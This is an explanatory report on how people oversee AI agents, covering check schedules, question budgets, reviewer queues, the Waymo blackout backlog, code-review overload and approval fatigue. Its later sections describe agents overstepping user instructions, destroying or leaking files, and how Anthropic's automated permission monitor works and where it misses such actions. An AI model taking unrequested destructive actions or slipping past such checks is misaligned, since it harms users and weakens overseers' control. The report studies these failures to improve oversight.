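*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P* × *V*(*j*) + Σ *q*(*m*) × [*D*(*m*) + *F* + *R*(*m*) + *V*(*m* − 1)]

where the sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, and

- *C* is the time to confirm the result at step *j*;
- *P* is the chance that all the steps since *i* are right;
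- *V*(*j*) is the least expected time still needed after step *j*;
- *q*(*m*) is the chance that the first mistake is at step *m*;
- *D*(*m*) is the time to inspect the steps from *i* + 1 to *m*;
- *F* is the time to explain the correction;
- *R*(*m*) is the time for the agent to redo steps *m* to *j*.

The formula leaves out the agent's first attempt at each step, which takes the same time under any schedule. A computer starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards to find the best next check from each point.

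In an example task with two steps, each step has an 80% chance of being right. A confirmation takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 5 and redoing one takes 60. The example omits *F* because the user has to explain every mistake no matter when they find it.

If the user checks after each step, confirming it takes 10 seconds. In 20% of checks, inspecting and redoing the step adds 65 seconds and another check. The expected time per step is (10 + 0.2 × 65) ÷ 0.8, or 28.75 seconds, so two steps take 57.5 seconds.

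With one check at the end, there is a 20% chance that the first step was wrong. Finding and repairing that error takes 5 + 120 seconds, and then the final check starts again. There is a 16% chance that only the second step was wrong. Finding and repairing that error takes 10 + 60 seconds, and checking the step again takes another 28.75. The total is (10 + 0.2 × 125 + 0.16 × 98.75) ÷ 0.8, or 63.5 seconds, so the extra check saves 6 seconds.

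If each step is instead right 90% of the time, checking only at the end is faster, taking 33.8 seconds compared with 36.7 for checking both steps. In a simulated 16-step task, Zhou and colleagues found that an agent with 70% accuracy per step needed a check after nearly every step, while one with 99% accuracy needed only the final check. Where accuracy varied, the schedule had more checks around the unreliable steps.

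They then tested the schedules with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every task with the scheduled checks and again with only a final check. The scheduled checks cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. Each confirmation also took 38% less time, because there were fewer steps to consider.

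Scheduled checks reduced the time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by about 2% when it went wrong midway, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late. Every run in the main comparison contained a mistake. About a third of runs would have none, according to the accuracy figures used to set the schedules, and the extra checks would only add time to those runs. The average saving in ordinary use would therefore probably be smaller than 13.5%.

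The model measures only time, so it gives a wrongly sent email no more weight than a wrongly cropped photograph. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. The model also assumes that the user can recognise a mistake. In three of the first study's eight cooking-game trials, people saw that the result was wrong but couldn't find the step that caused it.

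### Interruption budgets

Agents also stop to ask what the user wants, and an easy way to limit this is to cap the number of questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) calls such a cap an interruption budget and points out that it counts all questions equally. An agent wastes a customer's time by asking them to confirm the only order on their account, but only the customer can say whether they would accept a different product as a replacement.

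Their measure of burden therefore charges each question between 1 and 3 units:

1 + reading effort + avoidability

A language model scores each question from 0 to 1 on reading effort and avoidability. Reading effort is higher when a question is long, unclear or combines several requests. Avoidability is low only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task requires it and the user can supply it.

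To test the measure, two annotators compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions and judged which was more tiring. Excluding ties, they chose the conversation with the higher score 75% of the time. Most of the measure's predictive power came from avoidability, while the number of words in the questions predicted the annotators' choices little better than chance. People seem to mind an avoidable question more than a long one, though these annotators read transcripts and did not have to answer the questions themselves.

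The main experiment used eight language models and simulated customers in four kinds of customer service. Without a limit, the agents asked 2.84 questions per conversation on average.

| Questions allowed | Cut in burden | Loss in task score, in points out of 100 | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

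The agents kept 86–94% of their total score, but this overstates how well the budgets worked, because agents that asked nothing already earned much of that score. The last column better shows how much the agents lost under the budgets. Simply telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the burden by only 16%.

Models differed in how well they used their questions. In telecom support with no limit on questions, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 per conversation and gained 5.5 points from them, while the newer GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. The best limit was two or three questions for the three most efficient models and one for the other five. An organisation that sets the same limit for every agent will probably block some useful questions and allow some useless ones.

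Zhang and colleagues also had agents review each question before asking it, using a record of the customer's earlier answers. This reduced the burden by about another 13% at the same budget, mostly by removing low-value questions. Without the record, the agents discarded good and bad questions alike.

Scoring the questions an agent asks does not measure which questions it failed to ask. In a shopping test, customers had an average of seven unstated requirements, and even agents with no limit on questions discovered only 31% of them. The review made this slightly worse because it sometimes treated an option listed on a product page as the customer's preference. Budgets therefore need the same safeguard as flags, which is to check some of the cases where the agent did not ask.

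A cap on questions would also be dangerous if it covered approvals, since an agent that had used up its questions would go ahead without approval. The experiment avoided this by exempting confirmations that the customer-service rules required.

### Waiting for a good moment

Even a useful question can disrupt a person's work if it comes at a bad time. In two experiments with 50 people each, reported in *The Effects of Interruptions on Task Performance, Annoyance, and Anxiety* (Bailey, Konstan and Carlis, 2001) and *On the need for attention-aware systems* (Bailey and Konstan, 2006), interruptions in the middle of a task harmed performance and left people more annoyed and anxious. In the later experiment, they were more harmful there than between tasks. Long tasks also contain smaller breaks. In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey mapped the steps into which people mentally divide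 a task and used them to choose better and worse moments to interrupt.

Natural breaks can be very short. Horvitz recorded how long people looked at an email before opening the calendar, and found that they took longer over longer messages, up to a limit. LookOut could therefore wait until the user had probably finished reading. In the benefits office, the equivalent break comes after a reviewer closes one case and before they open the next.

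The wait for an agent to finish can also serve as a break. Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a side panel that lists decisions the agent has made without asking. In a study with 16 people, Sidecar helped participants notice gaps in their instructions while they could still think about them, and they switched away less often. It also increased their mental workload, especially when suggestions came too often or concerned steps too far ahead.

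Batching collects several requests and presents them together, so that people change tasks less often. The evidence for it is mostly indirect. If the office's 65 flagged cases interrupt reviewers one at a time, and reviewers need two minutes to get back to other work after each interruption, they lose 130 minutes a day. Five batches, one every 90 minutes, would reduce this to 10 minutes and save 100 units at the office's rate for reviewers' time. Each case would wait 45 minutes longer on average, or a tenth of a working day, for a total loss of 65 units. Batching is slightly better here, but not for claimants who lose 50 units a day by waiting.

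Questions sent to a reviewer in a batch should be kept separate. Zhang and colleagues count a message that bundles several requests as harder to read, and a reviewer who can give only one answer to five requests cannot refuse just one of them.

Under bounded deferral, a request to a busy person waits until they are free or a set time has passed, whichever comes first. *Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, 2005) examined how long that limit would need to be, using 4,803 busy spells from 113 Microsoft employees who had defined for themselves what counted as busy. The average spell lasted 43 seconds, and the great majority ended within two minutes.

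They also compared two employees' email with their busy spells over a week. Holding alerts for up to four minutes would have cut the number that arrived at busy times from 20 to 4 for one employee and from 80 to none for the other. Short waits can therefore avoid many interruptions at office computers, but a surgeon or an air traffic controller may be busy for much longer. The study did not measure whether fewer interruptions improved anyone's work.

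Holding messages back can also make people anxious to check for them. When Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) asked office workers to turn off email notifications for a week, some checked their email more often than before. A quiet display may help. In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a small window that shows an agent's progress in colour. The window is green when all is well, turns yellow and then orange as consecutive errors build up, and turns red after more than eight, when the agent pauses automatically. In their study, 30 people did arithmetic while an agent filled in a spreadsheet. They performed better overall with the window than with text updates, and it did not disrupt their arithmetic.

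The colours depend on software that compares the screen before and after each action. The window could therefore stay green while an agent efficiently carries out the wrong plan, and a single irreversible mistake would not turn it yellow. Such a display can supplement requests for approval but not replace them.

The worst use of deferral is to hold an urgent case until a convenient moment. Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, treat how long to wait as a separate decision, and for oversight the wait has to depend on the deadline. If a decision takes effect after a 30-minute hold and the check takes 6 minutes, a request that waits more than 24 minutes arrives too late for the check to be finished, even if it comes at a convenient moment.

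In practice the limit should be much shorter. Missing the window on an average flagged case in the invented office causes about 98 units of expected harm, while an interruption that wastes two minutes of a reviewer's time causes less than 2. If holding the request raises the chance of missing the window by even 2 percentage points, the office should interrupt the reviewer at once.

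## Reviewer capacity and waiting time

How long a case waits for review depends mainly on how close the reviewer is to being fully busy. The referral threshold determines only how many cases reach the reviewer. In the hypothetical benefits office, a check takes six minutes, but a case can spend hours in the queue first.

### How a six-minute check becomes a two-hour wait

Suppose one reviewer handles all the office's flagged cases. At six minutes each, the reviewer can finish 80 in an eight-hour day, and the software refers 65. Cases can still have to wait, because they arrive at uneven intervals and some checks take longer than others. If three cases arrive within a minute of each other, or one takes half an hour, the cases behind them are delayed, and the reviewer's idle time earlier in the day does not shorten the wait.

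The simplest formula in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average time from a case's arrival to the end of its check:

average time in the system = 1 ÷ (service rate − arrival rate)

The service rate is the number of cases the reviewer could finish in a day if they worked without breaks between cases, and the arrival rate is the average number of referrals per day.

| Referrals per day | Share of the reviewer's day spent on checks | Average time per case |
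|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 12 minutes |
| 65 | 81% | 32 minutes |
| 76 | 95% | 2 hours |
| 79 | 99% | 8 hours, a full working day |
| More than 80 | 100% | None, because the backlog grows without limit |

Increasing referrals from 65 to 76 adds 17% to the reviewer's work but nearly quadruples the total time each case takes, including waiting. A manager who tries to keep reviewers busy every minute therefore causes long waits, perhaps without knowing it.

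The formula assumes that cases arrive at random, independently of one another and at a steady average rate, and that none leaves the queue early. It also assumes that check lengths vary widely, with many short checks and a few long ones. It gives a long-run average, which the queue would take many months to reach at 79 referrals a day. If every check took exactly six minutes, the average wait for a check to start would halve, from about two hours to about one at 76 referrals a day. Few offices match these assumptions exactly, but waits rise steeply near full capacity in almost any queue with irregular arrivals or check lengths.

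### When many cases arrive together

The most dangerous of these assumptions is that cases arrive independently. A faulty payroll file can cause the software to flag dozens of claims at once. If the office still received an average of 65 referrals a day, but in batches of ten arriving at random times, the average time from referral to decision would rise from 32 minutes to nearly three hours, even though the reviewer's total work would stay the same. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) is one study of this problem.

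A surge also causes delays after it ends. Suppose 160 referrals arrive in one day and the reviewer finishes 80, leaving 80 waiting. From the next day, 65 new referrals arrive daily and the reviewer can finish 80, so the backlog shrinks by 15 a day and takes more than five days to clear. If the office normally received 76 referrals a day, clearing it would take 20 days. At the office's rate of 10 units of harm for each day a claimant waits, the surge causes about 2,500 units in the five-day case, mostly after the surge has ended.

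### Waymo and the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had 829 cars operating in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 PM, according to its filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service (Waymo, 2026).

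The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistance agent to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to go. This confirmation works as an approval gate with no time limit, because the car waits until an agent answers.

Some traffic lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 PM, Waymo began recalling some cars because its own sites had lost power. At about 5 PM, confirmation requests rose far above the usual level, and agents took longer to answer. Some cars stood at dark intersections while they waited, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 PM, the company suspended its service and hurried to park the cars or return them to depots. It resumed service the next day, except in limited areas still without power.

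The commission counts a "stoppage event" when a car stops for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 of these in the area during the eleven hours. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the other cars. The count includes cars held up by congestion, erratic drivers and ordinary traffic, not only by dark traffic lights, so it does not show how many cars were stuck waiting for an agent. Waymo also argues that it cannot always tell whether a stopped car needed the help.

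Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* adds that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It attributes the delays to a "concentrated spike" in requests, which created a backlog. The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new, and acknowledged that they needed to change to suit its current scale. A rule that produces a few requests an hour in a small fleet can produce far too many in a large one, even if each request is as reasonable as before.

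Waymo's filing mentions two cars that first responders had to move themselves. But the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported that at least three Waymos had obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Dispatchers, who knew best which cars were in the way, called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo apologised at a city hearing and said that the surge in assistance requests had slowed the hotline too.

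### A failure of planning

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because the company could not help so many cars at once. He said it should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble, and asked what would happen in an earthquake.

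In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered the road conditions unusual but foreseeable. He suspected that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause "spiraling delays", longer than a shortage of agents would cause by itself. Some Waymos were blocking other Waymos, so an agent who answered requests in order of arrival might clear a car that had nowhere to go. Smith was speculating, and although Waymo has since confirmed the backlog, it has not publicly explained how agents chose which request to answer next.

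The timing partly supports the critics. Waymo had signs of a blackout five hours before the surge, and its own sites lost power two hours before. But the cars were coping then, and a suspension at noon would have taken thousands of rides away from people in a city where some trains had also stopped. The stronger criticism is that Waymo had no alarm linked to the number of requests and took almost an hour to suspend service after that number rose sharply. It has since added one.

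Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time on 17 February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. The agents respond to requests and do not watch the cars continuously. Waymo also stresses the speed of the connection, with a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to agents in the US and 250 to those abroad. A short delay matters when a scene is changing quickly, but it does not affect how long a car waits for a free agent.

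Whether 70 agents are enough depends on how often cars ask for help and how long each answer takes. Suppose an answer takes one minute and each of the 3,000 cars asks once an hour. The agents would then receive 50 requests a minute and could answer 70. If a blackout made 500 of the cars ask every five minutes, those cars alone would send 100 requests a minute. These rates are hypothetical because the real ones are not public. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven driverless-vehicle companies it questioned, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often remote staff step in. Without that number, regulators cannot judge whether a company has enough staff for an ordinary day or a blackout.

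### Software teams that outgrew their reviewers

AI tools have produced a slower and longer-lasting surge in software development than Waymo's, which lasted hours. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the main program. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one company. Its technology chief had announced in June 2025 that each engineer should merge twice as many pull requests within a year.

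By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number per reviewer had doubled. If reviewers had kept checking everything with the same care, the queue would have kept growing. Instead, the share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by software rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

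On these rounded figures, the number of pull requests with a human comment still rose by about two-thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer continued to comment on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers' capacity for detailed work apparently changed very little.

Waiting times show the same pressure. Before the surge, 90% of pull requests that received a human comment were finished within about 63 hours of the first saved change. That time rose to about 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026. For all pull requests, it peaked at about 66 hours, then fell because more of them were bypassing human review. A manager looking only at the overall time could have wrongly concluded that reviewers had caught up.

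The share of the company's changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure can miss security flaws, outages, and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI, so other firms' results may differ. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller difference in open-source AI projects run by 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for those with such signs was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for much of it.

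Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied how AI tools affect the output of finished software. Among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share and manage code, they compared those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. Using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of saved changes by 180%, the number of projects by 50% and the number of releases by only 30%.

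Their explanation is that each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and that more of one cannot easily replace the other. In their model, if the previous stage's output grows by a factor *A* while human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

[0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25]^(−1/3)

As *A* becomes very large, the first term disappears and the result approaches 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by no more than 59%.

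Demirer and colleagues call this model highly stylised. They chose its two parameters to fit the results for autocomplete, and they did not measure review queues. Human effort in the later stages includes testing, coordination and design as well as review. Their study is therefore good evidence that something after the writing stage holds back releases, but only indirect evidence that review does. They also found that total use of newly published apps had not risen, a problem that faster review would not solve.

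He and colleagues observed the review stage directly. Output doubled despite the overload because the company let more changes through without human review. A check that people can skip may not look like a bottleneck, since work keeps moving while oversight shrinks. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and track code that nobody has read.

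### Keeping the queue under control

When referrals exceed reviewers' capacity, the backlog grows unless reviewing time increases or referrals fall. Other measures can change who waits, how soon someone notices the delay, and what happens to a case while it waits.

Spare capacity is the most dependable protection. At 76 referrals a day, adding a second reviewer to the same queue would cut the benefits office's average wait from two hours to less than eight minutes. The extra person would cost about 400 units a day, and each reviewer would be free for more than half the day. If the main purpose is to avoid the 2,500 units of harm from a 160-case surge, a permanent second reviewer is worthwhile only if such surges happen about once a week. For rarer surges, it is cheaper to train a colleague who normally does other work and can switch to reviewing within the hour.

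Two offices can also share their reviewers. If each has one reviewer and 76 referrals a day, combining their queues would cut the average time from two hours to about one without any new staff. The benefit comes from reviewers in a quiet office helping the busy one, so it disappears if the same faulty payroll file reaches both.

Reviewing the most urgent cases first can greatly reduce the harm from a backlog, though it adds no capacity. If eight of the 80 leftover claims come from people with no money for food, the reviewer can finish all eight in the first 48 minutes of the next day, and the others wait at most 48 minutes longer. In a traffic jam, the car to help first may be the one blocking five others. Emergency services need staff who are kept free during a surge of routine requests, and Waymo's hotline evidently had none.

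The lowest-priority work may never get done, however. The random sample of 20 unflagged decisions a day would bring the office's total to 85 checks a day, too many for one reviewer. If flagged cases always come first, the reviewer will complete at most about 15 of the 20 on a normal day and none while clearing a backlog. But a surge of flags may mean that the software has gone wrong, which is when the sample is most useful, so the office should reserve some time for the sample.

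A surge alarm gives the office time to act. The office normally receives about eight referrals an hour, but 20 an hour on the day of the surge. An alarm set at 16 referrals in an hour would probably go off within the first hour, when only about ten cases were waiting, and would give a false alarm every two or three weeks. An alarm that responds to the cause of the surge can go off even earlier. Waymo's new alarm responds to a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. On 20 December that rise began at about 5 PM, but a count of the dark signals themselves could have warned the company in the afternoon. Either kind of alarm helps only if someone has the authority to suspend service or call in staff and knows when to do so.

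Reducing the number of triggers reduces the surge itself. Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests for confirmation. In effect, one judgement about the region replaces hundreds about separate intersections. But a mistaken judgement could affect every car in the region, and some of the confirmations may have been preventing errors. The loss of protection depends on how good the answers were. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

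A blackout marker also removes only the requests that blackouts cause. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, quotes a letter in which San Francisco's mayor complained that driverless cars had blocked key streets by the end of the Independence Day fireworks. The mayor described cars struggling with heavy traffic and crowds, not with slow answers from agents, so this may not have been another overload of remote assistance. But the traffic lights were working, so a fix designed for dark signals would not have helped.

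A system can have a safe default for requests not answered in time without anyone predicting what will cause a surge. Waymo's cars waited where they were, but Smith argues that pausing in an active traffic lane, where a human driver would not, is not a safe fallback. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars typically pull over if they cannot communicate with an agent in time. A car should treat an agent who is too busy to answer like a lost connection. It also has to act early, because it may be unable to reach the kerb once traffic is gridlocked.

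Waiting is still a reasonable default for most flagged claims in the benefits office, since the backlog of 80 adds no more than about a day. A claimant with no money for food may not be able to wait that long. If the reviewer hasn't reached that person's claim by the end of the day, the office could make a small provisional payment and settle the rest after the review.

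## What repeated approval requests do to human judgement

A short review queue may mean that reviewers have time for every case or that they have stopped reading. AI agents make the second more likely because an agent may ask for permission dozens of times in an afternoon, and nearly every request is harmless. Approval fatigue has long been a concern with clinical alerts, and researchers have begun to measure it in people who supervise agents. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of the 21 agent systems they examined, all in use in April 2026, asked users to approve individual actions while the agent worked.

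### One dangerous command

Claude Code is a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. It writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, and until August 2026 it normally asked for approval before doing either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people answer these requests. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

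The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. An automated check blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check performed equally well throughout.

Fatigue can explain only part of this failure, because even near the beginning, testers approved about five of every six dangerous commands. They may not have understood what the commands would do, or they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could matter, and a rest break would not have helped with either problem.

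The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had nothing to lose. A developer whose own database was at risk might have looked harder. But people often take more care than usual when they know someone is evaluating them, so the results could be biased in either direction. Anthropic also doesn't report whether it assigned the timing of the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers, and part of the decline would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

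The company also does not report how often the testers refused safe commands. Someone who refused 14% of requests at random would have scored as well as the testers. In ordinary use, people refuse only about 3% of Claude Code's requests, so the testers probably did better than chance, but the experiment cannot show by how much.

Anthropic sells the product that did well in its test. It also published a comparison from real use, which avoids the test's artificial setting. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose which mode to work in, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work they did in each. An AI model also graded the harm, which could have affected the result.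 Willison (2026), a software developer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as the announcement, that constant approval requests do not keep people safe. Willison also notes that the check let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and wants more independent confirmation of the company's wider security claims.

In the invented benefits office, reviewers correct 80% of the wrong decisions they see. If they caught only 17%, holding the 65 flagged claims would prevent 1,360 units of harm a day and cause 975. If they caught 5%, it would prevent only 400 units, less than it caused, and the office would do better to stop checking. Reading a benefits claim is a different task from approving a command, so the office's reviewers could be far more accurate than this. The office would still have to measure their accuracy, both early and late in the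 day.

### How the automated check works

In Anthropic's "auto mode", many actions skip the check, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The agent can read files, and it can edit those inside the project folder because the user can review and reverse the edits later. A language model examines the rest, including most commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, tuned to block when in doubt, and reasons at length only about the actions it flags. In a test on 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff, the longer reasoning reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%.

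The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot affect its decision. It has to decide whether the user authorised the particular action. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (old parallel versions of the code), the model should block an attempt to delete the copies on a shared server, since the user may have meant only the local ones.

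When the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and either looks for a safer route or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and the user goes back to approving actions by hand. If no user is present when either limit is reached, the process ends.

The check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented to it. The company therefore says that auto mode does not replace careful human review of critical systems, and that someone who does read every request may be worse off with it. The later experiment used obviously dangerous commands, which presumably made its 89% easier to reach.

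In the experiment, the testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed. Requiring their approval for every command, in addition to the check, would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Adding a person who is as inattentive as these testers were gives little extra protection and may add a good deal of delay.

Another company has drawn the same conclusion as Anthropic. Gomes and McPeak, announcing an automated reviewer for the coding tool Cursor, also justify it by saying that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

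### Rejecting plans and rejecting steps

Claude Code can also present a plan for the user to approve before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to take a single action. This difference is good evidence that users have not got into the habit of agreeing with everything the agent proposes, but weaker evidence that they pay more attention to plans.

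A plan contains many choices, and one bad choice is enough to reject it. Suppose users object to 3% of individual steps, and each step in a plan gives them the same independent chance of an objection. They would then reject a plan of 16 steps with a probability of

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

So the whole gap could arise without any difference in attention. Real plans vary in their number of steps, and the steps are hardly independent, but the arithmetic shows that the two percentages alone are weak evidence of a difference in attention.

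Rejecting a plan also means something different from rejecting a single command. A user may send back a safe plan because they would prefer another design, which is easy to do before any work exists. When a user rejects a single command, the reason is more likely to be that it is dangerous or makes no sense. To compare attention directly, researchers would have to plant equally serious mistakes in plans and in single requests, then count how many people caught each.

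There is still a good argument for asking users to approve a plan. A plan shows how the steps fit together, which a request to run one command does not, and the user answers only once. The danger is that users may treat their approval as covering whatever the agent does next. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites interviews in which experienced developers took an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. But an agent that meets an obstacle may depart from its plan and take a dangerous step that the plan never mentioned. Approving a plan can replace many routine approvals, but a step that deletes shared data needs its own check.

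### Seven months of reviewing agents' code

The experiment on planted commands lasted one session per person. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for a slower change in people who review code written by AI agents. They followed 400 reviewers of public software projects and analysed 11,429 reviews from seven months of 2025. Each reviewer had reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents.

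The study found that approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% between each person's earlier and later reviews, while requests for changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%. Between the least and most experienced tenth of reviews, comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the number of words in them fell by 28%. Overall, 52% of reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, which suggests that reviewers had not become more lenient with everybody. The agents' changes did not get smaller either. But the agents may have improved, since all of them received updates during the year, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the quality of their code. If reviewers approved more of the agents' changes because there was less wrong with them, they were doing their job properly.

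When the analysis included both a reviewer's experience and the calendar date, experience predicted approval and the date hardly did. This is some evidence that improving code doesn't fully explain the rise in approvals, because newcomers would have seen better code too, and the date should then have mattered more. But experience and date rise together for any one reviewer, which makes their effects hard to separate.

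Yu and colleagues put more weight on the comments. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most, and Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of reduced inspection. The inference is weaker than it looks, because better code would produce the same correlation by giving reviewers less to comment on.

Workload may also have played a part. The median time between a change's submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because changes spent longer in the queue. Reviewers at the company that He and colleagues studied also approved more changes without comment as their workload grew. People can start approving more because they are used to the agent, have good reason to trust it or have run out of time, and the approval rate alone can't distinguish these causes. Tracking later defects in the approved changes would help to do so.

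### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Experienced users of Claude Code give the agent more freedom than new users do but also interrupt it more often, which suggests that experience does not only make people careless. In Anthropic's usage data, new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced do so in over 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. New users interrupt the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is the agent's work on one message from the user), and more experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic's explanation, reproduced in the Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), is that users shift from approving each action beforehand to watching and stepping in.

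In the terms used earlier, these users have moved from an approval gate to on-the-loop oversight. This may be sensible, because it moves their attention from requests that are nearly all harmless to moments when something looks wrong. But the interruption rate per turn overstates the change if experienced users also set longer tasks. Someone who gives the agent twice as much to do in each turn and interrupts nearly twice as many turns interrupts at about the same rate per action. Some of the rise in automatic approval may also come from users discovering a setting they would have chosen on their first day.

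Independent data confirm that people push back on agents, though mostly after the agent has acted. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers nearly 18,000 sessions that open-source developers agreed to share. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, but in 45.7% they corrected its work, rejected it or reported a failure. These users were plainly paying attention, but to whether the software worked, and an agent can produce working software after copying a password to somewhere it should not be.

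Users describe the same mixture. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The last figure is probably too low, because people tend not to notice or admit such a change. But 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If that is true, their scrutiny varies with the type of request, and an average detection rate hides this variation.

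Turning off the requests with no automated check in their place is a riskier response to fatigue. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents destroying, corrupting or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. Automatic approval was among the causes in 80 of them. In another group of 31, the user did get a request, but it showed a command whose effects were hard to understand. These counts don't show how often automatic approval goes wrong, because people are more likely to report problems than uneventful use.

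### Rules that users write in advance

People who keep giving the same answer to approval requests could instead give it once, as a rule. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as answering email and arranging a trip. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks the person had set, and seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

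One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI model referred to them, including all seven that went too far. The third group first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| Result | Approving every action | Model refers some actions | User-written rules |
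|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent on oversight | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
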